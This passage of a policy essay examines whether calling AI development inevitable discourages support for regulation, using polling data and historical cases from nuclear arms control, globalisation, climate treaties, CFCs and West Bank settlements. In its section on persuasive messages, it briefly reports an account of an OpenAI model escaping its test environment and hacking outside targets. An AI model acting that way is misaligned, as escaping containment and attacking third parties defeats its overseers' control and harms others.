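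Correcting that mistake requires only accurate information, so it is an attractive way to build a coalition. Pollsters could test whether people make the same mistake about AI by asking Americans how many other Americans support a pause and comparing the answers with the true figure.

### Expecting AI and wanting limits

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 US adults, provides the most direct figures on whether people expect AI to be stopped. Three-quarters expected developers to build expert-level AI, meaning autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across many tasks, and 15% expected something to prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%.

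Despite these expectations, most respondents supported regulation. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute reports that 73% of the same sample supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology was proven safe. Since 75% expected expert-level AI, at least 39% of the sample must have both expected it and supported a pause.

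The comparison between groups also goes against a simple discouragement theory. Among people who scored highest on a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do, 86% expected expert-level AI to be developed, compared with 59% of the lowest scorers. Yet the high scorers were more likely to favour strong regulation. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually likely to expect that something would prevent expert-level AI (25%), and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. Perhaps knowing more about AI makes people both more certain that it is coming and more worried about it. If so, this comparison wouldn't show whether the certainty also discourages them a little.

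The institute is not a neutral pollster. Its questionnaire told respondents that several large companies were already working on these systems, which may have raised the share who expected success. The institute also asked what will happen, not what governments could prevent.

Other surveys have asked related questions, but not directly what governments can do. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 2,064 adults thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. They may doubt the government's ability or just its willingness. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey that asked how predictable AI's consequences are, but a technology can have unpredictable consequences and still be easy to stop. The questions in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital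 Minds* (2025) measure whether people support slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it, not whether they think either is possible.

Americans still seem to want rules for AI despite their doubts about the government. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 83% of those who expected AI's effects to be very negative. In an Economist/YouGov poll, 71% thought AI was developing too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Most voters also aren't persuaded by the argument about China. In a Fox News poll, about eight in ten preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

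However, telling a pollster that you support regulation takes little effort. People who think AI is unstoppable might keep telling pollsters they support a pause but stop donating, protesting or voting on the issue. Their discouragement would weaken a coalition without showing up in any of these surveys.

### Does alarm mobilise people?

Many people who call AI unstoppable also call it dangerous, and the danger might motivate people more than the hopelessness discourages them. Psychologists have tested frightening messages extensively in public health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined experiments on more than 27,000 people and found that such messages had a moderate positive effect (about 0.29 standard deviations) on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when the message also told people they could do something about the threat. This suggests that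 a warning about AI would work best alongside a feasible remedy, but claims that AI is unstoppable deny that one exists.

The evidence on AI itself is weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI, assuming that nobody impedes AI development, rose from 50% to 70% after a public event on the subject at Harvard. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group, people chose to attend, and those who agree that the risk should be a priority may not act on it.

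Frightening people about extinction may also be a poor way to reach a wider public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 respondents, reports that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. Local harms already get people to act. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. The residents were opposing something nearby that they had a realistic chance of stopping.

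A real event can make a distant danger credible. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups on messages about AI, held in July and August 2026. The consultancy first cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. It then replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including the company Hugging Face. Many participants were horrified and no longer found the risk of catastrophe far-fetched. The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups were small and the consultancy also changed other parts of the script. Participants in the earlier round had supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

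Some conservative men in these focus groups worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would restrain China. This is the replaceability claim. Most of them still supported limits, through a binding international agreement. A handful of men is weak evidence, but their reasoning is sound, because the claim is an objection only to acting alone.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people that nobody can stop AI changes their support for regulation. The closest is probably *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, which presented AI to a nationally representative sample as either social progress or a Pandora's box. People who read the social-progress version supported AI more than those who read the Pandora's box version. A Pandora's box is both dangerous and impossible to close, so the result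 can't separate the effect of alarm from the effect of believing AI is inevitable. It also can't show whether the Pandora's box version lowered support or the social-progress version raised it.

Researchers could use existing methods to run the missing experiment on whether calling superhuman AI inevitable reduces support for a pause. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments in which a total of 7,867 US adults read short messages about what AI is and how it can be biased, then answered questions about policy. A similar experiment could tell one group that superhuman AI will arrive unless governments act, tell another that it will arrive whatever governments do, and give a third no message. If the second message lowered support for a pause from 64% to 59%, each group would need about 1,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting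 the difference. The researchers should also offer participants a chance to donate or write to a legislator, and ask what they expect other people and countries to do.

Even that experiment would be about the public, whereas a treaty depends on officials and company executives. Officials know more about AI policy than most survey respondents, hear from lobbyists and can change the outcome themselves, so an inevitability claim might affect them less. But Kay and colleagues found rationalisation only in people who cared about the outcome, and few people have more at stake in AI than those who build or regulate it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, offers some evidence that senators do reason from inevitability, though hearings can't show how the same senators would have acted without that belief. Executives may be even harder to study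 because their companies have a financial interest in what they say.

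## The same claim in nuclear, economic and environmental policy

Historians can study what ministers and executives did after hearing that something was unavoidable, which surveys can't. But history has no control group, so decisions that seem to show the power of such a claim may have a more ordinary explanation, such as money.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

Soon after Hiroshima, many people concluded that more countries would get the bomb. OShei (2012) writes that the only real secret had been that the weapon would work, and that its spread then looked like a matter of "when" rather than "if". The United States tried to prevent it with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under the control of an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. By the end of 1964, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested bombs.

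Fatalism probably had little to do with that failure. The Soviet Union already had a bomb programme, and the plan would have let the United States keep its weapons until the controls were working. OShei suggests that major powers like these were perhaps always going to want the bomb. The people who called its spread inevitable may have been right on that narrow point.

Forecasts about other countries were much less accurate. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) reprints John F. Kennedy's warning, made before he became president, that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Only China became a nuclear power in that time, though Kennedy may have meant countries able to build a bomb rather than countries that had one.

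Kennedy's better-known forecast came in March 1963, when a reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. He replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful", and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. Kennedy was defending the talks to the public and to the Senate, which would have to approve any treaty by a two-thirds vote. He meant the warning to build a coalition, and a partial test ban followed that August.

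Some officials doubted that anyone could stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In January 1965, three months after China's first test, Roswell Gilpatric's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation reported to President Johnson that there was "a significant diversity of views within the Government" on the question. Its own members had disagreed at first. They concluded that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". They expected that if India or Japan built a bomb, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would follow, and then probably Germany, and that this process might begin within months. Yet they agreed unanimously that a major effort to stop the spread "has promise of success", and that even partial success would justify it.

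Secretary of State Dean Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations, according to a White House memo in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, so the White House allowed no public discussion of the report. It is unclear from the memo whether Rusk thought the goal was impossible or just not worth the trouble it would cause with allies. The committee's proposals still led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009). The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam's presidency concludes* (2026).

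*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states today. South Africa also built bombs but dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. Nine is far below the 15 to 25 that Kennedy forecast, but his figure was a guess, and his forecast for 1964 had already proved too high before the treaty existed, so some of the gap must be due to bad forecasting.

### Treaty or guarantees?

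The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves little credit for other countries' restraint. Five recognised nuclear powers existed when states ratified it, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. Most American allies held back because they believed the United States would defend them. Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain, and South Korea and Japan are now considering the same. By contrast, Oh believes that the treaty and the arms-control talks between Washington and Moscow "played major roles".

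The Gilpatric committee listed seven countries of concern that the United States should press to join a treaty, and their later choices allow a rough check. France already had the bomb. Germany and Japan had American protection and stayed non-nuclear, as the guarantee theory predicts. Sweden and Egypt had no formal American guarantee, but they joined the treaty and also stayed non-nuclear. India and Israel never joined and built weapons. This pattern is consistent with the treaty having worked, but membership may only reflect what each country had already decided, since a government that wants a bomb has an obvious reason not to sign.

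The two explanations also overlap. The committee recommended offering India protection against nuclear attack in return for a promise not to build weapons, and strengthening the defence commitment to Japan if necessary. But it thought that measures aimed at single countries were unlikely to work without a general prohibition. Miller (2015) cites a harsher account, in which the superpowers wanted the treaty mainly to stop West Germany and India, and asked everyone to sign so that it would look fair. By that standard the treaty succeeded with West Germany and failed with India. The historian Francis Gavin writes that the United States used a mixture of treaties, alliances, guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action on friends as well as enemies. There is no way to test how the Cold War would have gone without one of these measures. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* warns that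 scholars don't really know why there has never been a thermonuclear war, and similar caution seems right when explaining why some countries never built bombs.

This dispute matters less than it seems to for judging claims of inevitability. Even if guarantees were the main cause, governments still prevented something that many of their own officials doubted they could prevent. The dispute matters more for anyone who wants to copy the treaty. A promise of defence gave West Germany much of the security that its own bomb would have, whereas the Free Beacon argues that Washington cannot offer suitable guarantees for an AI treaty. Access to an ally's models might be a partial substitute, but it would do nothing for relations between the United States and China, which are not allies.

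The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could still fail. In May 2026, its members ended their review conference without an agreed text for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already cut a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a replacement for New START, the treaty that limited their arsenals until it expired in February. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, reports that the divisions remained six months later.

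### "There is no alternative"

Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, used the slogan "there is no alternative" to defend her economic programme in the early 1980s. By the 1990s, politicians on the left were making a related claim about globalisation. They argued that investors could now move their money anywhere, so a government that taxed or regulated too much would drive them away. In 2005 Tony Blair told the Labour Party's conference that people might as well debate whether autumn should follow summer as debate globalisation. His audience included trade unionists who wanted more protection from markets. They were a looser coalition than the one behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no single agreement to unite them.

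In a 2002 article, the political scientists Colin Hay and Ben Rosamond examined this kind of talk in Britain, France, Germany and Italy. They found that politicians frequently used it strategically. They also argued that such ideas become institutionalised and normal, and so come to limit what political actors think is possible. If they are right, later politicians can come to accept a claim that was first made cynically. For example, a minister might blame investors for a cut she wanted anyway, and ten years later her successors don't ask whether investors would really have left. But Hay and Rosamond studied what politicians said, so their work can't show how policy would have differed if politicians had said something else.

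Some economic policies did become harder to sustain once money could move easily between countries, but politicians turned this into the much broader claim that they had no choice. In 1981 France's president, François Mitterrand, tried to restrain markets by nationalising banks and raising public spending. Money left the country, and after repeated devaluations of the franc his government gave up the attempt and turned to austerity in 1983. Yet Denmark and Sweden have remained very open to trade while collecting more than 40% of national income in tax. Governments in rich countries cut their headline rates of corporate tax heavily from the 1980s, but revenue from the tax did not fall as a share of their economies.

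Where the constraint was real, it applied mainly to countries acting alone. A country that raises its corporate tax may lose investment to its neighbours, but not if they raise theirs too. More than 130 countries agreed on this basis in 2021 to a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals. The deal weakened in 2025, when the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions. Still, the fear of capital flight, which had long discouraged countries from raising taxes on their own, became the main argument for an international minimum.

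In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) writes that states outside the European Union have hesitated to pass AI laws out of the same fear, that they might lose a competitive advantage or drive innovation elsewhere. The French and Scandinavian experiences suggest that some rules would drive companies out but many wouldn't, so the risk is worth assessing for each rule and company.

### Climate agreements

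In climate policy, opponents of limits often argue that one country's cuts are futile because others will go on emitting. The US Senate took up this argument in July 1997, while governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol. It resolved, 95 to 0, that the United States should not sign a treaty that limited emissions from rich countries but not developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

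The Kyoto Protocol set targets for industrial countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012, but set no limits for China or India. The United States never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. The countries that stayed in met their targets, some by buying credits, and many with help from the collapse of Eastern European industry in the 1990s. Global carbon dioxide emissions still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Kyoto failed to restrain global emissions, which supports Koonin's point that states resist costly agreements.

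The senators were right that developing countries' emissions would grow, and China's passed America's within ten years. But their refusal took the largest emitter of the time out of the treaty and gave others a reason to doubt it. It is hard to say how much the belief that Kyoto would fail contributed to its failure, because the second half of the Senate's resolution was about cost, and senators from coal states had reason to vote for it regardless of what they expected China to do.

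The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, or 2.3–2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges. Both estimates are lower than the 3–3.5°C projected before Paris, but they still exceed the agreement's goal of staying well below 2°C.

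It is unclear how much of that improvement is due to the agreement, because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries also became much cheaper. Some of the fall in price came from national policy. Germany paid generously for solar power when it was expensive, China then built factories on a vast scale, and every other country could buy the cheaper panels. People who say that acting alone is futile tend to overlook that one country's effort can make the same step easier for others.

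The futility argument is also weaker for emissions than for frontier AI. If one country cuts its emissions by a tonne, the global total falls by a tonne minus any emissions that move abroad with production, and most estimates put that leakage at well under half. The most advanced developer sets the AI frontier, so a developer that stops alone delays it by no more than its own lead. A climate treaty therefore still does some good if half the world ignores it, while an AI treaty might do very little if one leading country does.

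### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support the treaty.

DuPont resisted at first. After two chemists suggested in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, a spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Consumer companies dropped CFCs from their spray cans anyway, and federal agencies then restricted that use. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped set up a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and stopped funding research on alternatives. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's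 chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more, so the survival of CFCs looked inevitable without a rule.

After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, came to believe that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry took decisive action to prevent it. In September 1986 the Alliance announced that it would support international limits. DuPont then said that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective" and that alternatives could be on sale in volume in about five years if the incentives were there.

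DuPont had seen what happened when the United States restricted spray cans alone. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, US manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result, while European firms kept selling. This experience fit the replaceability claim, but DuPont's managers drew a different conclusion from it than AI companies usually do. They expected to face a rule at home whatever happened, so they wanted one that would bind their rivals too.

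The treaty governments adopted a year later froze CFC production at 1986 levels and scheduled cuts of about half by 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. More of the industry then came to expect regulation. A manager at an electronics firm explained why his industry hadn't waited for DuPont's replacement for a cleaning solvent: "The writing was on the wall." Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Each firm that switched had less reason to oppose the next limit, so the belief that CFCs would be phased out helped bring about the phase-out.

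In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within about a week DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Joseph Glas's *Du Pont's position on CFCs* urged all countries to speed up ratification of the Montreal Protocol. The Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that Congress was by then considering bills that went further than the treaty. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 and to create a fund to help developing countries comply.

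DuPont's conversion was less clear-cut than this suggests. When governments agreed the treaty in 1987, a DuPont spokeswoman said there was no need for treaty-imposed cutbacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, quotes the company telling Congress that year that no crisis demanded "unilateral regulation", though that was consistent with wanting an international rule. Smith (1998) finds that DuPont explained itself differently to different audiences, which makes its real strategy hard to determine, and that its partners in the Alliance felt betrayed.

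Profit is the obvious alternative explanation for DuPont's support for regulation. The two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and DuPont expected to sell the substitutes at five to ten times the price, with fewer competitors. Customers would not have paid that while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont needed regulation to create the market. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty required political will and scientific knowledge as well as economic incentives. The expectation of regulation was at most one cause among several. Maxwell and Briscoe also relied partly on help from DuPont officials, who by then had good reason to remember their own decisions as farsighted.

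Still, profit alone doesn't explain the timing. CFCs had been a poor business for years before 1986, and DuPont had identified several substitutes but shelved the research. The prospect of regulation made the substitutes worth selling.

DuPont supported a treaty that negotiators had watered down, which it preferred to stricter American rules. It wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere, but the treaty began with a 50% cut over more than a decade. The treaty turned out well because governments kept tightening it. Slides from EESI, a Washington environmental institute, put the protocol's climate benefit at five to six times Kyoto's target, since CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Mack McFarland, who wrote the slides, had been DuPont's atmospheric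 scientist. DuPont (2022) still supported the treaty's latest amendment, which covers some of the substitutes for CFCs.

Maxwell and Briscoe did not expect climate policy to follow the same course as CFC policy. Fewer than half a dozen major producers stood to gain from replacing CFCs, and the cost was a small part of the price of each refrigerator. Limits on carbon dioxide impose heavy costs on particular industries, while the benefits are spread over everyone.

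### Which outcome, and who can still change it

DuPont's managers and Blair's trade unionists both heard that they couldn't win. For the trade unionists, who heard that the policy they wanted was impossible, this was a reason to give up. DuPont's managers heard that a policy they opposed was coming, which gave them a reason to stop fighting it and negotiate the terms while they still could. A claim of inevitability therefore weakens whichever side is told it can't win, and that can be the side opposed to regulation.

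The effect of such a claim also depends on whether its audience believes it can still change the outcome. Kennedy and the Gilpatric committee described a future as grim as any fatalist's, but they told people who could negotiate a treaty or offer a guarantee that there was still time. In 1997, the Senate heard that American emissions cuts would be pointless without China's. The senators used this as a reason to stay out of a treaty, whereas DuPont and the countries that agreed on a minimum tax used the same kind of argument to support a broader agreement.

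For AI, this suggests that advocates of regulation might gain by persuading companies that binding rules are coming. AI companies have less reason to believe this than DuPont did, because DuPont had already faced one set of American restrictions and could see more coming, whereas AI developers watched California's governor veto SB 1047. AI developers also have far more to lose, since CFCs were a marginal business with replacements available. Oh makes a similar point about the genetic engineers who voluntarily halted some experiments in the 1970s, when their field had little commercial value. A company that earns most of its revenue from frontier models has no substitute to sell, so if it expects regulation it may just lobby for a weak version. Maxwell and Briscoe advise looking for the firms that would gain from a rule. In AI, those might be developers that already pay for extensive safety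 testing and would like their rivals to bear the same cost.

These four cases can't show how often claims of inevitability are wrong. They are famous partly because governments tried to do something. Where such a claim persuaded everyone not to try, there was no treaty, conference or broken pledge, so historians have little to write about. Some of those outcomes were unavoidable, and others might have been avoided if people hadn't believed the claim.

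## Claims that an occupation has become irreversible

Claims of inevitability are easier to check when they include dates and numbers. Many Israelis, Palestinians and foreign diplomats gave both in the early 1980s, when they concluded that Israel could no longer give up the West Bank or soon would be unable to. The US Defense Intelligence Agency commissioned the political scientist Ian Lustick to study the question. In *The "Irreversibility" of Israel's Annexation of the West Bank and Gaza Strip* (1985), Lustick collected forecasts from both sides and considered whether an Israeli government that wanted to withdraw still could.

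Israel captured the West Bank from Jordan and the Gaza Strip from Egypt in the war of 1967. Labor governments then built some Jewish settlements there, which they regarded mostly as security outposts or bargaining chips. The United States wanted Israel to return most of the land in exchange for peace. But the Likud party, which took power in 1977, believed the whole territory belonged to Israel, and it built settlements so no later government could trade the land away.

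### Five minutes to midnight

The number of settlers in the West Bank, excluding East Jerusalem, rose from 4,200 in 1977 to about 17,000 in 1981. Tens of thousands more Israelis lived in East Jerusalem. Likud then won a second term, and in November 1982 it began a campaign to attract people who had no particular wish to be pioneers. Families could buy a home in the West Bank for much less than in Israel, and builders got land at a 95% discount. The housing ministry spent 44% of its 1982 budget on this and other West Bank projects.

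Meron Benvenisti, a city planner and former deputy mayor of Jerusalem, wanted Israel to withdraw from the West Bank. He ran a research project that gathered more data on the territory than the Israeli government had. In October 1982 he told an audience in Washington that it was "5 minutes to midnight". He expected 100,000 Israelis to be living in the West Bank within 36 months, after which no Israeli government could give it up. In a survey published in April 1984, he wrote that "the critical point has passed".

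Benvenisti's argument depended on the kind of settler as well as the number. A family that moved to the West Bank for a bigger flat and cleaner air presumably already thought of the area as part of Israel, and more such families would make it harder for other Israelis to see it as occupied. They would also vote to protect their homes. He expected 115,000 settlers by 1991, enough to block any party that proposed to give up territory. He thought Palestinians would keep leaving for jobs in the Gulf, so Israel could absorb the land without losing its Jewish majority.

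Others set even shorter deadlines. In January 1983 the Israeli journalist Yehuda Litani thought seven weeks was a fair estimate of the time left for a territorial compromise. In February Elias Freij, the Palestinian mayor of Bethlehem, put it at two months, and in March he thought there might be another year. In August Hirsh Goodman of the *Jerusalem Post* wrote that the point of no return "has been reached, or will be reached within two or three years at most".

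Lustick describes a "mood of paralysis and despair" among Israelis who opposed annexation. In 1984 several of them told him about "internal emigration", their term for giving up on politics and concentrating on private life. The writer Amos Elon thought the opposition had lost the will to resist and the belief that resistance could succeed. Twersky (1984) attributed Benvenisti's influence on liberal activists partly to their "predilection to despair", and observed that Benvenisti was more ambiguous in Hebrew than in English.

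This is unusually direct evidence that a claim of irreversibility can discourage people, but it comes from conversations and newspaper columns, and nobody counted how many activists dropped out. The activists had also just lost a second election and were watching the government build rapidly, which would have discouraged them even if Benvenisti had published nothing.

### The same claim, for and against annexation

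Supporters of annexation made the same forecast as a promise. In November 1982 Mikhael Dekel, Likud's deputy agriculture minister, pointed out that the army had removed 6,400 settlers from the Sinai desert that spring. The West Bank and Gaza by then had about 25,000, which would make removal harder but still possible. With 100,000 there, he said, even a Labor government "will be unable to hand over" any of the land.

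Dekel and Benvenisti thus agreed on the number and its consequences. It had already appeared in settlement plans that Matitiyahu Drobles, an official of the World Zionist Organization, drew up in 1978 and 1981. In the statements Lustick collected, nobody explains why a government could remove 50,000 people but not 100,000. A round number can be a good target for a building programme without being a limit on what governments can do.

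One of Prime Minister Menachem Begin's closest confidants thought Benvenisti was "scientifically proving" that Likud had eliminated the option of compromise. If that made opponents despair, it would help the government, and officials gave Benvenisti privileged access to their planning documents.

Peace activists welcomed Benvenisti's work while he said there were five minutes left, because his warnings put pressure on apathetic Israelis and timid American diplomats. They turned on him when he said the time had run out, because that meant the hawks had won. Leading doves called him a defeatist and a heretic, and he said, "I've been attacked more by the doves in Israel than by the hawks." The doves also had another reason to reject his conclusion. If withdrawal was impossible, they would have to choose between a Jewish state that permanently denied Palestinians equal rights and a shared state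 that was no longer Jewish.

Lustick reports that officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) were reluctant to admit that a point of no return was near, since Israel and the United States could then have demanded concessions before it was too late. Jordan's King Hussein, who feared that Israel would push Palestinians into his country, warned openly about the point of no return.

Lustick also writes that an American spokesman at the United Nations in August 1983 called solutions that involved dismantling the settlements "unrealistic". The American explanation in the official record, the UN Security Council's *2461st Meeting* (1983), doesn't contain that word. Just after the United States vetoed a resolution that 13 of the 15 members supported, its delegate, Charles Lichenstein, said he did not believe it was "at all practical or even appropriate" to call for dismantling the existing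 settlements, because their future was a matter for negotiation. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. vetoes censure of Israeli settlements* reported the remark in much the same terms.

Lichenstein also repeated President Reagan's call for a freeze on settlements and never said that Israel could not remove them. Still, negotiators would now start from the assumption that the settlements might stay. The PLO's observer, Zehdi Terzi, objected that this turned land seized by force into a bargaining chip.

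### What the forecast left out

Benvenisti's projections relied heavily on the government's own plans. The most important, from 1983, aimed for 100,000 settlers by 1986 and required public spending of roughly $450 million a year. But the 1984 election produced a coalition of Labor and Likud in the middle of an economic crisis, and the 1985 settlement budget was only $24 million. The government shelved major roads meant to make commuting easy. Benvenisti's own project counted 42,600 settlers in the West Bank at the end of 1984.

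Officials disagreed even about the current number of settlers. In February 1985 Drobles, by then co-director of the department that planned the settlements, claimed there were 51,000 in the West Bank. Five months later the department's new co-director reportedly put the number at only 20,000 in the West Bank, Gaza and the Golan Heights together.

The expected Palestinian emigration also declined as jobs in the Gulf became scarcer and Jordan restricted travel. In 1981 about 15,800 more Palestinians left the West Bank than returned, but the difference fell to 4,000 in 1983 and to zero in the first half of 1984. Lustick calculated that 100,000 settlers would include about 50,000 voters, enough for at most three of the 120 seats in the Israeli parliament, and they would split among several parties.

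That last calculation may underestimate the settlers' influence. Israeli governments are coalitions that can fall over a few seats, so an organised minority can have influence far beyond its share of the vote. But this is also true of 40,000 settlers, so it doesn't explain what would change at 100,000.

Lustick concluded that there was probably no single point beyond which withdrawal would be impossible. He thought the idea of a point of no return was more important as a polemical device "to exhort or discourage opponents of annexation", depending on the speaker. Benvenisti used it to exhort them in 1982 and to discourage them in 1984.

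### Two thresholds

Lustick also rejected the doves' usual reply that Israel could still do anything it liked, only with somewhat more difficulty. He thought the politics of withdrawal could change abruptly and described two thresholds at which this happens.

A state crosses the institutional threshold when a government that wants to withdraw has to worry more about violence and challenges to the state's authority, such as an army mutiny or attacks on the legitimacy of parliament, than about losing its majority or the next election. Lustick judged that Likud's settlement drive had taken Israel across this threshold in the West Bank and Gaza, and that withdrawal had become "an order of magnitude more difficult" than in the early 1970s. But withdrawal remained possible for a government willing to take the risk.

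A state crosses the psycho-cultural threshold when the overwhelming majority of its citizens stop regarding the territory's future as a question, and no ambitious politician would raise it. Lustick's example was the part of Galilee that Israel captured in 1948. Israeli newspapers still called it occupied territory in 1949, but within a few years Israelis saw it as part of the country. He thought Israel had not crossed this threshold in the West Bank, except perhaps in East Jerusalem, because Israelis were constantly arguing about the West Bank.

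Language matters a good deal to the psycho-cultural threshold. In 1981 Israel's state broadcaster replaced the term "West Bank" with the biblical "Judea and Samaria". At the Security Council in 1983, Clovis Maksoud of the Arab League complained that the Israeli delegate had started calling settlements "villages", since dismantling a village sounds much worse than dismantling a settlement.

Lustick thought that even crossing the psycho-cultural threshold would not make annexation permanent. He thought change would then be likely within thirty or forty years rather than five or ten, and would come through war, secession or a new political alliance between Arabs and Jews.

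His scheme explains more than a count of settlers does, but it is harder to use for prediction. Opinion polls might show whether a territory's future is still in question, but nobody can be sure how violent the resistance to a withdrawal would be until a government attempts one. In 1995, after Israel had agreed to hand parts of the West Bank to Palestinian rule, an Israeli opponent of the agreement assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin. Lustick had this kind of danger in mind, though the state survived and the handover of Palestinian cities went ahead.

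### Withdrawals that did happen

Israel evacuated Sinai in April 1982, just as the despair over the West Bank was growing. It had promised to return the desert in its peace treaty with Egypt. Begin's own government removed the settlers, whose homes and businesses had cost more than half a billion dollars. The town of Yamit, with 5,000 residents, had been the largest settlement beyond Israel's pre-1967 border.

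Likud had never been as attached to Sinai as to the West Bank, so the evacuation was a fairly easy test. Through the rest of 1982 the settlers' journal, *Nekuda*, published long discussions of the defeat. Contributors concluded that the settlers needed better propaganda and far more people, and the journal welcomed the campaign for suburban settlers when it came.

Mark Heller, an Israeli analyst who favoured a Palestinian state, wrote in a 1983 book that bitterness over the Sinai evacuation made another forcible removal of settlers "virtually inconceivable". Before the evacuation of Gaza, a leading settlement rabbi ruled that "It shall not happen," according to Avner Inbar's *The Irreversibility Myth* (2013). In 2005 Prime Minister Ariel Sharon, who had helped to build the settlements, removed all of the settlements in Gaza and four in the West Bank. The Forward's *Why Israel's Occupation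 Is Becoming Irreversible* says 8,500 people were removed from Gaza and describes the violence and outrage that followed.

The withdrawal from Gaza split Sharon's party but did not endanger the state. Either Lustick overestimated the danger or it had never been as great in Gaza as in the West Bank. He had noted in 1985 that nobody expected Jews to make up much more than one percent of Gaza's population. After removing the settlers, Israel still controlled Gaza's airspace, its coast and most of its border, and Israeli troops returned in force during the war that began in October 2023.

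French Algeria is a harder test. France had ruled it for more than a century and legally treated it as part of France, and about a million European settlers lived there. In 1958 the conflict over Algeria brought down the Fourth Republic, the French system of government since 1946. Charles de Gaulle then took power and, despite attempts by soldiers and settlers to stop him, accepted Algerian independence in 1962. Lustick describes this as France crossing back over the institutional threshold. A 2021 essay in Jadaliyya, an online magazine about the Middle East, argues that in 1954 most reasonable people would have found it preposterous that Algeria could be independent within a decade.

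France's withdrawal from Algeria shows that a state can leave a territory with far more settlers than the West Bank had in 1985. But the war there killed hundreds of thousands of people, and most of the settlers fled within months of independence. Israelis also have security worries that the French did not, because the West Bank is a few miles from Israel's largest cities, while the Mediterranean separates France from Algeria.

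Indonesia invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony, in 1975 and declared it a province the following year. The United Nations never recognised the annexation, but some governments accepted it. In January 1978 Australia's foreign minister, Andrew Peacock, said it would be unrealistic to keep refusing to recognise that East Timor was in fact part of Indonesia, and Australia later gave the annexation full legal recognition. Peacock's statement was weaker than a claim that the annexation could never be undone, but it had much the same practical effect on Australian policy. According to the Jadaliyya essay, the annexation was in practice less contested than Israeli rule in the West Bank and Gaza.

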